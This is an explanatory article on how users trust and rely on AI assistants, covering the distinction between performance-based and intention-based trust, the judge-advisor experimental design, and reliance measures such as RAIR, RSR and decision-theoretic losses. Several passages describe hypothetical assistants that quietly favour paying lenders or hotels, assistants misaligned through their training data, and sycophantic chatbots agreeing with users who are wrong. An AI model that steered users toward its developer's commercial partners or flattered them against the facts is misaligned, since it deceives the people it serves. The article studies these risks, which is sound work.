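# Performance-based and intention-based trust in AI assistants, and how well users calibrate their reliance

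## What it means to trust and to rely on an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. Trust in an assistant is the attitude that leads a person to leave part of a question or task to it without checking everything it produces. Researchers in psychology, engineering and philosophy distinguish trust based on the quality of the assistant's work from trust based on the motives people attribute to the assistant or the company behind it. They also ask whether people use the assistant's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong.

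Suppose a user is choosing between two loans, one repaid over seven years and the other over four at a higher monthly cost. The user pastes both sets of terms into an assistant, which recommends the longer loan. To decide whether to trust the recommendation, the user needs to know whether the assistant can add up interest and fees correctly and notice the penalty for early repayment. The user also needs to know whether the assistant is acting in their interest or favouring a lender that has an arrangement with its maker. These are separate questions, because an assistant can calculate accurately and still favour the lender, or be built purely to help borrowers and still get the sum wrong.

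### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

In everyday speech, "trusting the assistant" can mean thinking well of its advice or acting on it, for example by signing a loan it recommended. Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. They place both in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more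 effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also raise or lower reliance without changing trust.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition in research on organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. This puts trust slightly closer to an intention than Lee and See's definition does. Both definitions require that something is at stake, and neither counts the act of relying as trust. A borrower who follows the assistant's advice because the offer expires at midnight and nobody else is awake has relied on the assistant, but may trust it very little.

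People can rely on a system more or less than their stated trust suggests. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), whose work Lee and See review, found nearly the reverse. People said they preferred automated aids to human aids, but were then more likely to leave the automated ones unused. The two results come from different tasks some two decades apart, so they do not settle which pattern is typical, but they do show that researchers cannot simply infer reliance from survey answers or trust from usage logs.

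A user's trust is also distinct from the assistant's trustworthiness, which is whether the assistant has the qualities that would make trusting it sensible. Everett and colleagues point out that users have access only to *perceived* trustworthiness, an impression they form from limited cues, which can be too favorable or too unfavorable. Engineers can make a system safer and more accurate, but they cannot program how trustworthy users perceive it to be.

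### The grounds of trust, under several names

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes a person seem worthy of trust, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. A colleague trusted with technical analysis may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles the person trusting them finds acceptable. A loan assistant that always ranked paying lenders first would be following a principle consistently, but few borrowers would credit it with integrity because they would not find that principle acceptable.

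Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor may know the profession thoroughly and be scrupulously honest but have no particular attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confide past mistakes. A well-meaning mentor who knows little about the company can also do real damage. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but subordinates respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

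Lee and See adapted this scheme to machines using three terms: *performance* (what the automation does, and how reliably it has done it), *process* (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence. The match is close for performance but looser for the other two. Someone who trusts a loan calculator because it applies the right compound-interest formula is judging its process, but that is closer to judging its competence than its honesty. Similarly, Everett and colleagues note that one questionnaire based on Lee and See's scheme includes, under "purpose", a question about whether designers made the system for a specific task, which doesn't rule out a bad one.

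Malle and Ullman (2021), working on trust in robots, divided trust differently. As Everett and colleagues present their model, performance trust covers reliability and capability, while moral trust covers being ethical and sincere. Sincerity, meaning that the system comes across as genuine and authentic, had received less attention in research on trust between people. Everett and colleagues expect it to matter more for assistants built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, because these have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements. Users often have to decide whether a false statement reflects a lack of sincerity or a lack of capability.

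*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a philosophical paper by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, presents a scheme written specifically for assistants, which uses the terms competence and alignment. Competence means having the skills to do what one is supposed to do. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, which they say includes both integrity and benevolence.

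| Scheme | Devised for | Trust based on ability | Trust based on motives or principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | People in organisations | Ability | Integrity; benevolence |
| Lee and See | Automation | Performance | Process; purpose |
| Malle and Ullman | Robots | Performance trust: reliable, capable | Moral trust: ethical, sincere |
| Manzini and colleagues | AI assistants | Competence | Alignment |

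The same main division appears in every row, though the names vary. From here on, *performance-based trust* is trust based on the assistant's ability, as the user judges it from the assistant's output or record. *Intention-based trust* is trust based on motives or principles the user attributes to the assistant or its developer. It has two components, benevolence and integrity.

The meaning of benevolence changes between the definitions in the table. For Mayer and colleagues, it excludes the profit motive, as when the mentor helps without any outside reward. Manzini and colleagues, like Lee and See, use a weaker definition, which requires only that the other party's intentions and motivations line up with one's own. A company that gives honest loan advice because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions would meet the weaker definition but not the stricter one. Its good conduct also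 lasts only as long as the incentive does, so users have a reason to care about the distinction even when today's advice is sound.

The evidence is mixed on how far users separate the two grounds for trust. According to Everett and colleagues, Lalot and Bertram (2025) found that the perceived ability, benevolence and integrity of a chatbot formed a single underlying factor of trustworthiness, which suggests that people who rate it highly on one tend to rate it highly on the others. In other studies, the weight of each ground varied by system. A preprint covering 20 AI systems found that judgements of performance and morality were both associated with overall trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis likewise found that performance predicted trust less well for chatbots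 and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Much of the literature has not separated the two grounds, and some widely used questionnaires combine "reliable" and "has integrity" into one score.

### The assistant and its developer

The loan example has a second complication, because "it" in "is it on my side?" may refer to the program or to the company that made it. Manzini and colleagues treat these as two separate targets of trust, each of which can succeed or fail on competence and on alignment. That gives four ways in which the recommendation could go wrong:

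- The assistant lacks competence: it miscounts the fees.
- The developer lacks competence: the company never tested the assistant on loan comparisons and does not know that it miscounts fees.
- The assistant is out of line with the user's interests by accident: it learned from forum posts in which enthusiasts promoted long loans, and it repeats their preference although nobody at the company wanted that.
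- The developer's interests diverge from the user's: the company earns a commission on the longer loan and built the assistant accordingly.

Manzini and colleagues give parallels for the last two. Their example of accidental misalignment is a medical assistant that gives compelling but unsafe advice because its developers trained it further on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness. Their example of a divergent developer is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as something like a trusted friend who knows their tastes, but its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The bookings may be competent and may give no sign of this arrangement.

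Trust in an assistant's developer is harder to ground than trust in the assistant itself. A user can test the assistant on a few sums with known answers, but the company knows what the assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has passed, and the user mostly does not. Evidence about these has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's documented practices or outside oversight. Workplace research gives another reason to treat the two kinds of trust separately. Lee and See cite a finding by Tan and Tan (2000) that employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on more distant matters such as organisational support and justice. This finding may not carry over to software, but liking a chatbot and approving of the firm behind it are probably different attitudes.

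Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the split is a simplification. One company may train the model, another may turn it into the product the borrower sees, and a third may supply the loan listings. Each could have its own stake in the answer.

### The dispute over whether trust applies to machines

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting an AI assistant at all, because trust involves more than reliance. To rely on something, such as a chair, is to predict from its past performance how it will behave, and to act on that prediction. To trust someone is also to expect something *of* them, and so to be open to betrayal as well as disappointment. Philosophers disagree about what that expectation rests on. One account, associated with Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), bases it on the other person's goodwill. Another, set out in Katherine Hawley's "Trust, distrust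 and commitment" (2014), bases it on a commitment the other person has taken on. On this argument, an AI system has neither goodwill nor commitments, so people can only rely on it. Ryan (2020) is among those who draw this conclusion, and Everett and colleagues summarize the view as holding that calling this reliance trust is misleading and possibly dangerous. Part of the danger is that describing a system as trustworthy can shift responsibility from the people who built it onto the system.

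Manzini and colleagues collect three replies, which vary in strength.

One reply to the objection that machines lack motives and commitments is that trust in a machine can derive from trust in people. Users trust the assistant because they trust those who designed, tested or certified it, and these people do have motives and commitments. Lee and See made a related point in 2004, when they wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The reply is sound, but it largely concedes the objection, since the trust is in the people. It is also incomplete for systems that learn from data. Their behaviour can depart from what their developers intended, so even a correct belief in the developers' goodwill does not guarantee anything about the assistant's next answer.

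Another reply is that many users know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relation as one of trust. Its proponents argue that dismissing this experience as an error overlooks the people whom such a relation exposes to misuse of the technology. A defender of the traditional view can accept all of this and still answer that feeling trust towards something does not make it an appropriate object of trust. The reply is therefore a stronger reason to study users' trust than to conclude that it is justified.

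The remaining reply is that mere reliance presupposes regular, predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack because they are complex and opaque and act with more freedom than a hammer or a rule-based program. Manzini and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty allows the concept of trust to apply to AI, since uncertainty is a basic ingredient of trust. Their reply shows that the chair is a poor comparison, but not that people trust AI in the philosophers' sense, since an unpredictable tool might simply call for less reliance. Manzini and colleagues note that uncertainty about a person comes from the possibility that the person's motives are not what one hoped, whereas uncertainty about an AI system comes from its opacity and autonomy and the complexity of its surroundings. They also accept that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone.

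Some philosophers use the word confidence for a middle position between trust and bare reliance. A patient who knows nothing about the character of a hospital's doctors may still expect proper treatment, because licensing, professional norms and law constrain how the hospital operates. In the loan example, the user would depend on the assistant because a regulator penalises biased financial advice, without having any view about the assistant's or the company's motives. On this view, people who cannot judge the other side's motives, and whose interests may conflict with that side's, should want guarantees that reduce the need for trust.

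People attribute motives to AI assistants, whether or not the systems have any. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found "I trust the AI" natural and sensible but rejected the same sentence about the moon or a number. This is evidence of how people are willing to talk and weaker evidence of what moves them when money is involved, but it fits a long line of research in which people apply social rules to computers. Moral trust as a psychological state requires only that the user treat the system as having good or bad intentions. Even Mayer and colleagues' definition, written for human coworkers, requires that the truster *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. A borrower who believes that the assistant wants to help will act on that belief, and may lose money as a result, even if the philosophers are right that the assistant has no wants.

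### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

More trust is therefore not better in itself. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, pilots relied on the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

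In users' behaviour, *over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, or worse than what the user would have produced alone. *Under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right, or better than what the user would have produced alone. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on the assistant only when it is right. Manzini and colleagues add that under-reliance can be a social problem, because if distrust is concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies have harmed, those groups may miss out on benefits that others get.

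Calibrated reliance requires more than an overall match between trust and accuracy. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user therefore accepts 80 of them at random, the user will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. This user lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and See's related ideas are *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is whether trust tracks particular functions and moments. A borrower with high specificity might trust the assistant to explain what an early-repayment penalty is but would check its arithmetic, and would reconsider both habits after an update.

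People's statements about their trust in a chatbot can be a poor guide to whether that trust is calibrated. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of those who used such models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These answers alone do not show whose trust is calibrated. Unchanged trust, for example, is reasonable only in someone who already expected errors. Some respondents apparently lost trust during the survey itself, after seeing an example, although the system they used had not changed. One said that they trusted the answers fully when an error would not matter and only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.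 Higher stakes justify more checking, but they do not make the assistant less accurate. Like many people, this respondent used "trust" both for how accurate they expected the assistant to be and for how little they needed to check it.

All of this is easier to apply to performance than to intentions. A user can compare a wrong total with the right one. But an assistant that favours a paying lender may state every figure correctly and show its bias only by never mentioning the cheaper third loan. The user can then check every number in the answer and still not know whether the assistant's motives deserved trust.

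## How calibrated reliance is measured

To tell whether a person follows an assistant only when it is right, researchers need to know the correct answer and the answer the person would have given without help. Everyday use seldom records either. If a borrower comparing loans would have picked the seven-year loan anyway, choosing it after the assistant recommends it is no evidence of reliance. Most experiments therefore have people answer each question twice, before and after the advice.

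### Answer, advice, answer

The design comes from research on advice between people, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only recommends. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, put a simulated AI assistant in the advisor's place. In one of their studies, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options each, such as whether it takes three or four units of DNA to encode an amino acid. Each question had four steps:

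1. The participant picks an answer alone and states how confident they are in it.
2. The assistant's answer appears, with a confidence figure such as 85%.
3. The participant answers again, either keeping the first answer or changing it.
4. The correct answer appears, and the participant rates their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

Participants went through 30 questions in this way. In a parallel study, doctors read patients' symptoms and chose among four possible diagnoses. Some experiments leave out the last step, in which participants learn the correct answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, but saw the correct answers only for two practice reviews, so they had little chance to learn how good the AI was.

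Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Four showed the advice together with the question, and some of these also used the two-step design. When people see the advice from the start, their final answer may match it because of the advice or by coincidence, and researchers cannot tell from the data which happened.

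Recording a participant's first answer still leaves some cases ambiguous. If a participant thinks a review is fake, the AI agrees, and the participant sticks to "fake", it is unclear whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Older measures keep these cases, so a participant who was already wrong and received the same wrong advice counts as over-relying on it. Schemmer and colleagues also object on ethical grounds, because it matters whether an AI led a competent person into a mistake or failed to prevent one the person would have made anyway. The field has not settled on one approach. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two sorted outcomes by whether the technology's influence on the person had helped or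 harmed.

### From counting switches to scoring them

The simplest measures record how often people go along with the assistant. The *agreement rate* is the share of all final answers that match the assistant's. It includes cases in which the two agreed from the start, so it can be high for a person who never changes their mind. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the assistant's answer.

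Where the answer is a number and people can move part of the way, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a borrower guesses that a loan will cost €4,000 in interest, the assistant estimates €6,000, and the borrower settles on €5,500. The weight of advice is 1,500 / 2,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the borrower ignored the advice, and 1 means the borrower adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero.

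All of these measures leave out whether the advice was right. If the true interest was €4,500, the borrower would have done better with a weight of 0.25. For questions with a correct answer, *over-reliance* and *under-reliance* take correctness into account. Srinivasan and Thomason calculate over-reliance as the share of disagreements with a wrong assistant in which the person switches to its answer. They calculate under-reliance as the share of disagreements with a right assistant in which the person does not switch.

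Schemmer and colleagues instead measure how often people respond correctly to advice. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share in which the person ended up right. Among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person stayed right. Both run from 0 to 1, and perfect calibration means scoring 1 on each.

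An invented example shows why both are necessary. Two users each disagree with an assistant on 100 two-option questions, so exactly one side is right each time. For each user, the assistant is right in 70 cases and the user in 30.

| Measure | Calculation | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | Switches ÷ all disagreements | 77/100 = 0.77 | 77/100 = 0.77 |
| Over-reliance | Switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements where the advice is wrong | 21/30 = 0.70 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
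| Under-reliance | Refusals of right advice ÷ disagreements where the advice is right | 14/70 = 0.20 | 2/70 = 0.03 |
| RAIR | Wrong first answers put right ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 56/70 = 0.80 | 68/70 = 0.97 |
| RSR | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 9/30 = 0.30 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| Correct final answers | Right advice taken + wrong advice refused | 56 + 9 = 65 | 68 + 21 = 89 |

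The two users have the same switch rate, although User B gets 24 more answers right. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish them either. If each user also had 100 questions on which they and the assistant agreed throughout, it would be 177/200, or 0.885, for both. User A would do better by following the assistant every time, which would give 70 right answers. User A's choices are still better than random, since someone who switched in a random 77% of cases would get about 61 right (0.77 × 70 + 0.23 × 30).

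Adding RAIR and RSR also gives a quick test of discrimination. A person who switches without regard to whether the advice is right accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so their RAIR and RSR add up to 1. User A's add up to 1.10 and User B's to 1.67.

By this test, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study were close to chance at telling right advice from wrong. Those who received plain advice had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which add up to 1.015. They accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly kept their first answers, whatever the advice. In a second group, the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, and the sum was 1.08, which is better but still close to chance. The task was to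 tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, which is hard. Participants working alone were right only about 55% of the time, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the advice.

With two options, over-reliance is 1 minus RSR, and under-reliance is 1 minus RAIR. With three or more options, a person and an assistant can disagree and both be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's measure of over-reliance includes these cases but RSR leaves them out, so over-reliance no longer equals 1 minus RSR.

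Papers also use the same names for different measures. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that divide the counts of both over-reliance and under-reliance by *all* disagreements. User A's over-reliance is then 21/100, or 0.21, instead of 0.70. This score falls when the assistant makes fewer mistakes, even if the user is just as likely to accept each one. A reader who finds "over-reliance of 20%" in one paper and "70%" in another has to check the denominators before concluding that the participants differed.

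RAIR and RSR also show when a person and an assistant together do better than the assistant alone. The person adds value by overruling wrong advice and loses value by overruling right advice. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a condition:

RSR × (cases of wrong advice) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases of right advice)

Only disagreements with the assistant affect the result here. User A gains 0.30 × 30 = 9 answers by overruling the assistant and loses 0.20 × 70 = 14, so their score is five below 70. User B gains 21 and loses 2. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for users like B, whose results beat both the assistant and their own unaided work. Neither group in the hotel-review experiment met this demanding standard.

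### Following too often, or failing to tell

A user may follow an assistant too often, or follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate these two faults and produces contradictions.

User A answered 65 questions correctly, compared with 30 they would have answered correctly alone and 70 for the assistant. Scoring below the assistant suggests that they relied on it too little. But 21 of their 35 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and only 14 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues found the same conflict in published experiments.

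Their solution is to compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. For both users this is 0.77. They then calculate several scores:

- The *rational baseline* is what one gets by choosing the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 70.
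- The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and each time picks the answer more likely to be right.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* is the best score this ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that case-by-case judgement could add, and Guo and colleagues use it as their unit of measurement:

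reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

If the questions contain enough information for an ideal reader to spot every one of the assistant's errors, the rational benchmark is 100, with a reliance level of 0.70, and the unit is 100 − 70 = 30. An ideal reader forced to switch 77 times would accept all 70 pieces of right advice and 7 wrong ones, for a score of 93. Both users therefore have a reliance loss of 7/30, or 0.23. User A's discrimination loss is (93 − 65)/30, or 0.93, and User B's is (93 − 89)/30, or 0.13. User A's main fault is in choosing *which* advice to follow, so teaching them to be more suspicious of all advice would do little to correct it.

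The remedy depends on which loss is larger. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may only need to be told the figure. Someone who knows the figure but does not examine individual cases may need a stronger incentive or a better display of the information.

The same switch rate can be too high in one setting and too low in another. If nothing in the questions helps users spot the assistant's errors, they do best by following it every time, because it is right in 70% of disagreements. A person who switches to its answer 77% of the time is then under-relying. If every error is visible, the ideal rate is 70%, and the same person is over-relying. Saying that users "follow AI too much" therefore assumes something about how well they could have spotted its errors.

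Guo and colleagues measure loss in the task's payoff, such as points or money, because some mistakes are more avoidable than others. Following wrong advice that looked 10% likely to be right is a worse failing than following wrong advice that looked 51% likely to be right, but a simple count of mistakes treats them the same. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and found that following the AI too often or too rarely explained only a small part of what participants lost.

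The framework is demanding to apply, however, because researchers have to estimate how likely the AI and the person are to be right, given everything on the screen, to calculate the rational benchmark. This is feasible for a short list of features about a defendant or a borrower, but much harder for a page of free text, where there is no obvious limit to what a clever reader might notice.

The distinction between reliance and decision quality also matters for judging attempts to improve reliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. In the example, a person who chooses at random when to follow the assistant's advice raises their accuracy from 61% to 70% by following it 100% of the time instead of 77%, without getting any better at spotting errors. An experiment that reported only accuracy would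 show an improvement, but that improvement would shrink if the assistant became less accurate.

### What trust questionnaires ask

All of these measures concern behaviour. For the attitude, researchers ask people, and what they find out depends heavily on the wording.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separately scores the two kinds of trust in Malle and Ullman's scheme, performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (ethical, sincere). Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used its second version, on a scale from 0 to 7, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Labels warning that a chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. The difference between the two drops is small and could be due to chance, but a single trust score could not have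 shown it.

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust with a single score by averaging participants' ratings of four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were general statements that the participant could trust the AI and that it was trustworthy. The third was about performance and mentioned "reliable support". The fourth was about benevolence, and whether the AI would keep "my best interests in mind". A participant who thought the AI was accurate but indifferent to them could therefore get the same score as one who thought it was well-meaning but useless.

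The four statements had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far answers to different items rise and fall together, of 0.89 out of a possible 1. This does not show that they measure one thing. Alpha would also be high if people had a single overall impression of the AI, as in Lalot and Bertram's study, or if they had no idea how a program that sorts hotel reviews could have their interests in mind and copied their answer to that statement from the other items.

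Five of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the Trust in Automation questionnaire, which has a wider range. Srinivasan and Thomason describe it as covering reliability and competence, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust, and overall trust in automation. Competence describes the system, intentions describe its developers, and the general tendency to trust describes the person filling in the form. Someone who trusts machines easily will score higher whatever the assistant is like. Adding the answers together can also hide the distinction between the program and the company, which matters to a borrower worried about commissions.

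Srinivasan and Thomason wanted a measure quick enough to use after every question, so they asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. They interpreted the rating as a judgement of the AI's reliability, but participants could understand such a short question in more than one way. The doctors in their study were right 74% of the time without help, and the AI was right 71% of the time. A doctor who knew both figures could give a high rating because the AI was about as accurate as a colleague, or a low one because it rarely provided information the doctor didn't already have.

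Researchers also differ in whether they ask people to rate the AI's likely accuracy on each question or to rate the AI as a whole. An overall rating cannot show discrimination. Two users might both correctly rate the assistant 7 out of 10 because it is right in 70% of the cases where they disagree with it, even if only one of them can tell which cases those are.

### Why a trust rating cannot stand in for reliance

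People's stated trust is related to their behaviour, but too loosely for researchers to ask about trust instead of measuring behaviour. The strength of the relationship depends on how researchers test for it.

In the hotel-review experiment, the link between trust and appropriate reliance was tiny. The standardised coefficient linking trust to RAIR was 0.06, which means that a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher would have a RAIR only 0.06 standard deviations higher. For RSR it was −0.05. Both were statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept both its right answers and its wrong ones, with no sign that they were better at telling the two apart.

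This experiment may understate the link. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, and never learned how accurate the AI was. Each also saw only eight pieces of wrong advice. Because participants were right on their own about half the time, a typical person's RSR was based on roughly four cases, which makes the score too rough to correlate strongly with any other measure.

Srinivasan and Thomason found a much stronger relationship when they compared each trust rating with what the person did on the next question. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, against 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. The doctors learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they could base their ratings on its performance. But nobody could have guessed from the ratings alone that doctors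 would reject so many correct diagnoses even when their trust was not low. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried several ways of estimating people's trust from their interactions with the AI, but none could reliably identify when trust was especially high or low.

Other kinds of self-report have the same weakness. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard and a conversational assistant for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", or how willing people said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. The word "intended" is apt because people can mispredict their own behavior. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, mention an experiment in which car shoppers were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They conclude that neither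 satisfaction nor confidence in an answer can adequately replace measuring appropriate reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues' warning labels point the same way, since they lowered trust without reliably weakening the influence of the chatbot's advice.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers usually choose how often the assistant errs. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but they selected the reviews participants saw so that it was wrong on half of them. In their main studies, Srinivasan and Thomason generated the answers and confidence figures themselves instead of using a working model, with an accuracy of 71% for one version of the assistant and 64% for another. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also simulated the AI.

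This choice makes practical sense, because it is hard to measure how people respond to errors when the assistant makes few. But it affects what the results mean for better assistants. Suppose the assistant in the worked example were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements, and both users kept their RAIR and RSR. User A would get about 78 right and User B about 96, while a person who always followed the assistant would get 95. User B's advantage over blind following would shrink to less than one answer, from 19 when the assistant was right 70 times. That advantage could still matter if the rare errors were serious. Both users' scores would probably change too, since people who seldom see errors may stop looking for them.

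The stakes are also low. Srinivasan and Thomason paid all participants, including doctors, a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, and Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers who do online tasks for small payments. People may check more carefully when their own money or health is involved, and if so, such experiments exaggerate over-reliance. But a tired borrower worried about a deadline may check less than a participant with nothing else to do.

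Participants in experiments can usually only accept or refuse the advice, whereas outside the laboratory the sensible response to a doubtful answer is often to look it up. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which a switch rate combines. For example, one borrower may doubt the assistant's figure for the early-repayment penalty, confirm it in the contract and then use it, while another uses it without doubting or checking it. Both count as having followed correct advice, although only the first would have been safe if the figure had been wrong. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. They recommend recording what people do during the task, such as opening a source or revising an answer.

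Asking for a first answer changes the task as well. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain their participants' low RAIR. People who have worked through a problem alone are also better prepared to notice bad advice. Many chatbot users ask before they have worked through the problem or settled on an answer. Their chat records contain no first answer, so researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR from them. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing answer from how other people do on the same questions without help, but acknowledge that this would also be an approximation.

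Reliance is hardest to measure when a task has no correct answer. All the measures of over-reliance and under-reliance need one, and Raees and Papangelis note that the output of text-generating systems often has none. A cover letter can be better in one respect and worse in another, and its writer can keep half of a suggestion, so researchers on writing assistants use measures such as how much of the suggested text survives. When an AI advises someone on whether to forgive a friend, researchers can observe whether the person changed their mind, but not whether they were right to do so. Switch rates also don't record two things described in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors: agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people less critical of its reasoning, and people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

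## Learning from an assistant's record of right and wrong answers

A borrower who has seen an assistant miscount the fees on three loans has good reason to check its figures on the fourth. Performance-based trust can improve through such experience, but only if the user finds out whether an answer was correct, adjusts their initial expectation of how often the assistant is right, and uses the new expectation to predict how it will do on the next task, which may be of a different kind. Learning can fail at any of these steps, and in everyday use people often never find out whether the answer was correct.

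### Starting expectations and updates

The Beta distribution, a standard way to represent an uncertain belief about a success rate, could model how users learn from an assistant's record. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, count the right and wrong answers a user has seen, or feels as if they have seen, and the expected accuracy is a / (a + b). For example, a newcomer might think the assistant is right eight times in ten, and hold this view about as firmly as if they had already checked ten answers. Their belief would be Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. Each answer the user then discovers to be right adds 1 to *a*, and each one they discover to be wrong adds 1 to *b*.

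| What happens next | Belief | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
| Four errors, and the user learns of all of them | Beta(8, 6) | 0.57 |
| Four errors, and the user learns of none of them | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
| Four errors, and the user takes them all for right answers | Beta(12, 2) | 0.86 |
| Four right answers, and the user confirms all of them | Beta(12, 2) | 0.86 |

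A user who mistakes four wrong answers for right ones ends up with the same belief about the assistant as a user who has confirmed four right answers. People can make this mistake when they have no feedback and judge answers by cues such as fluency.

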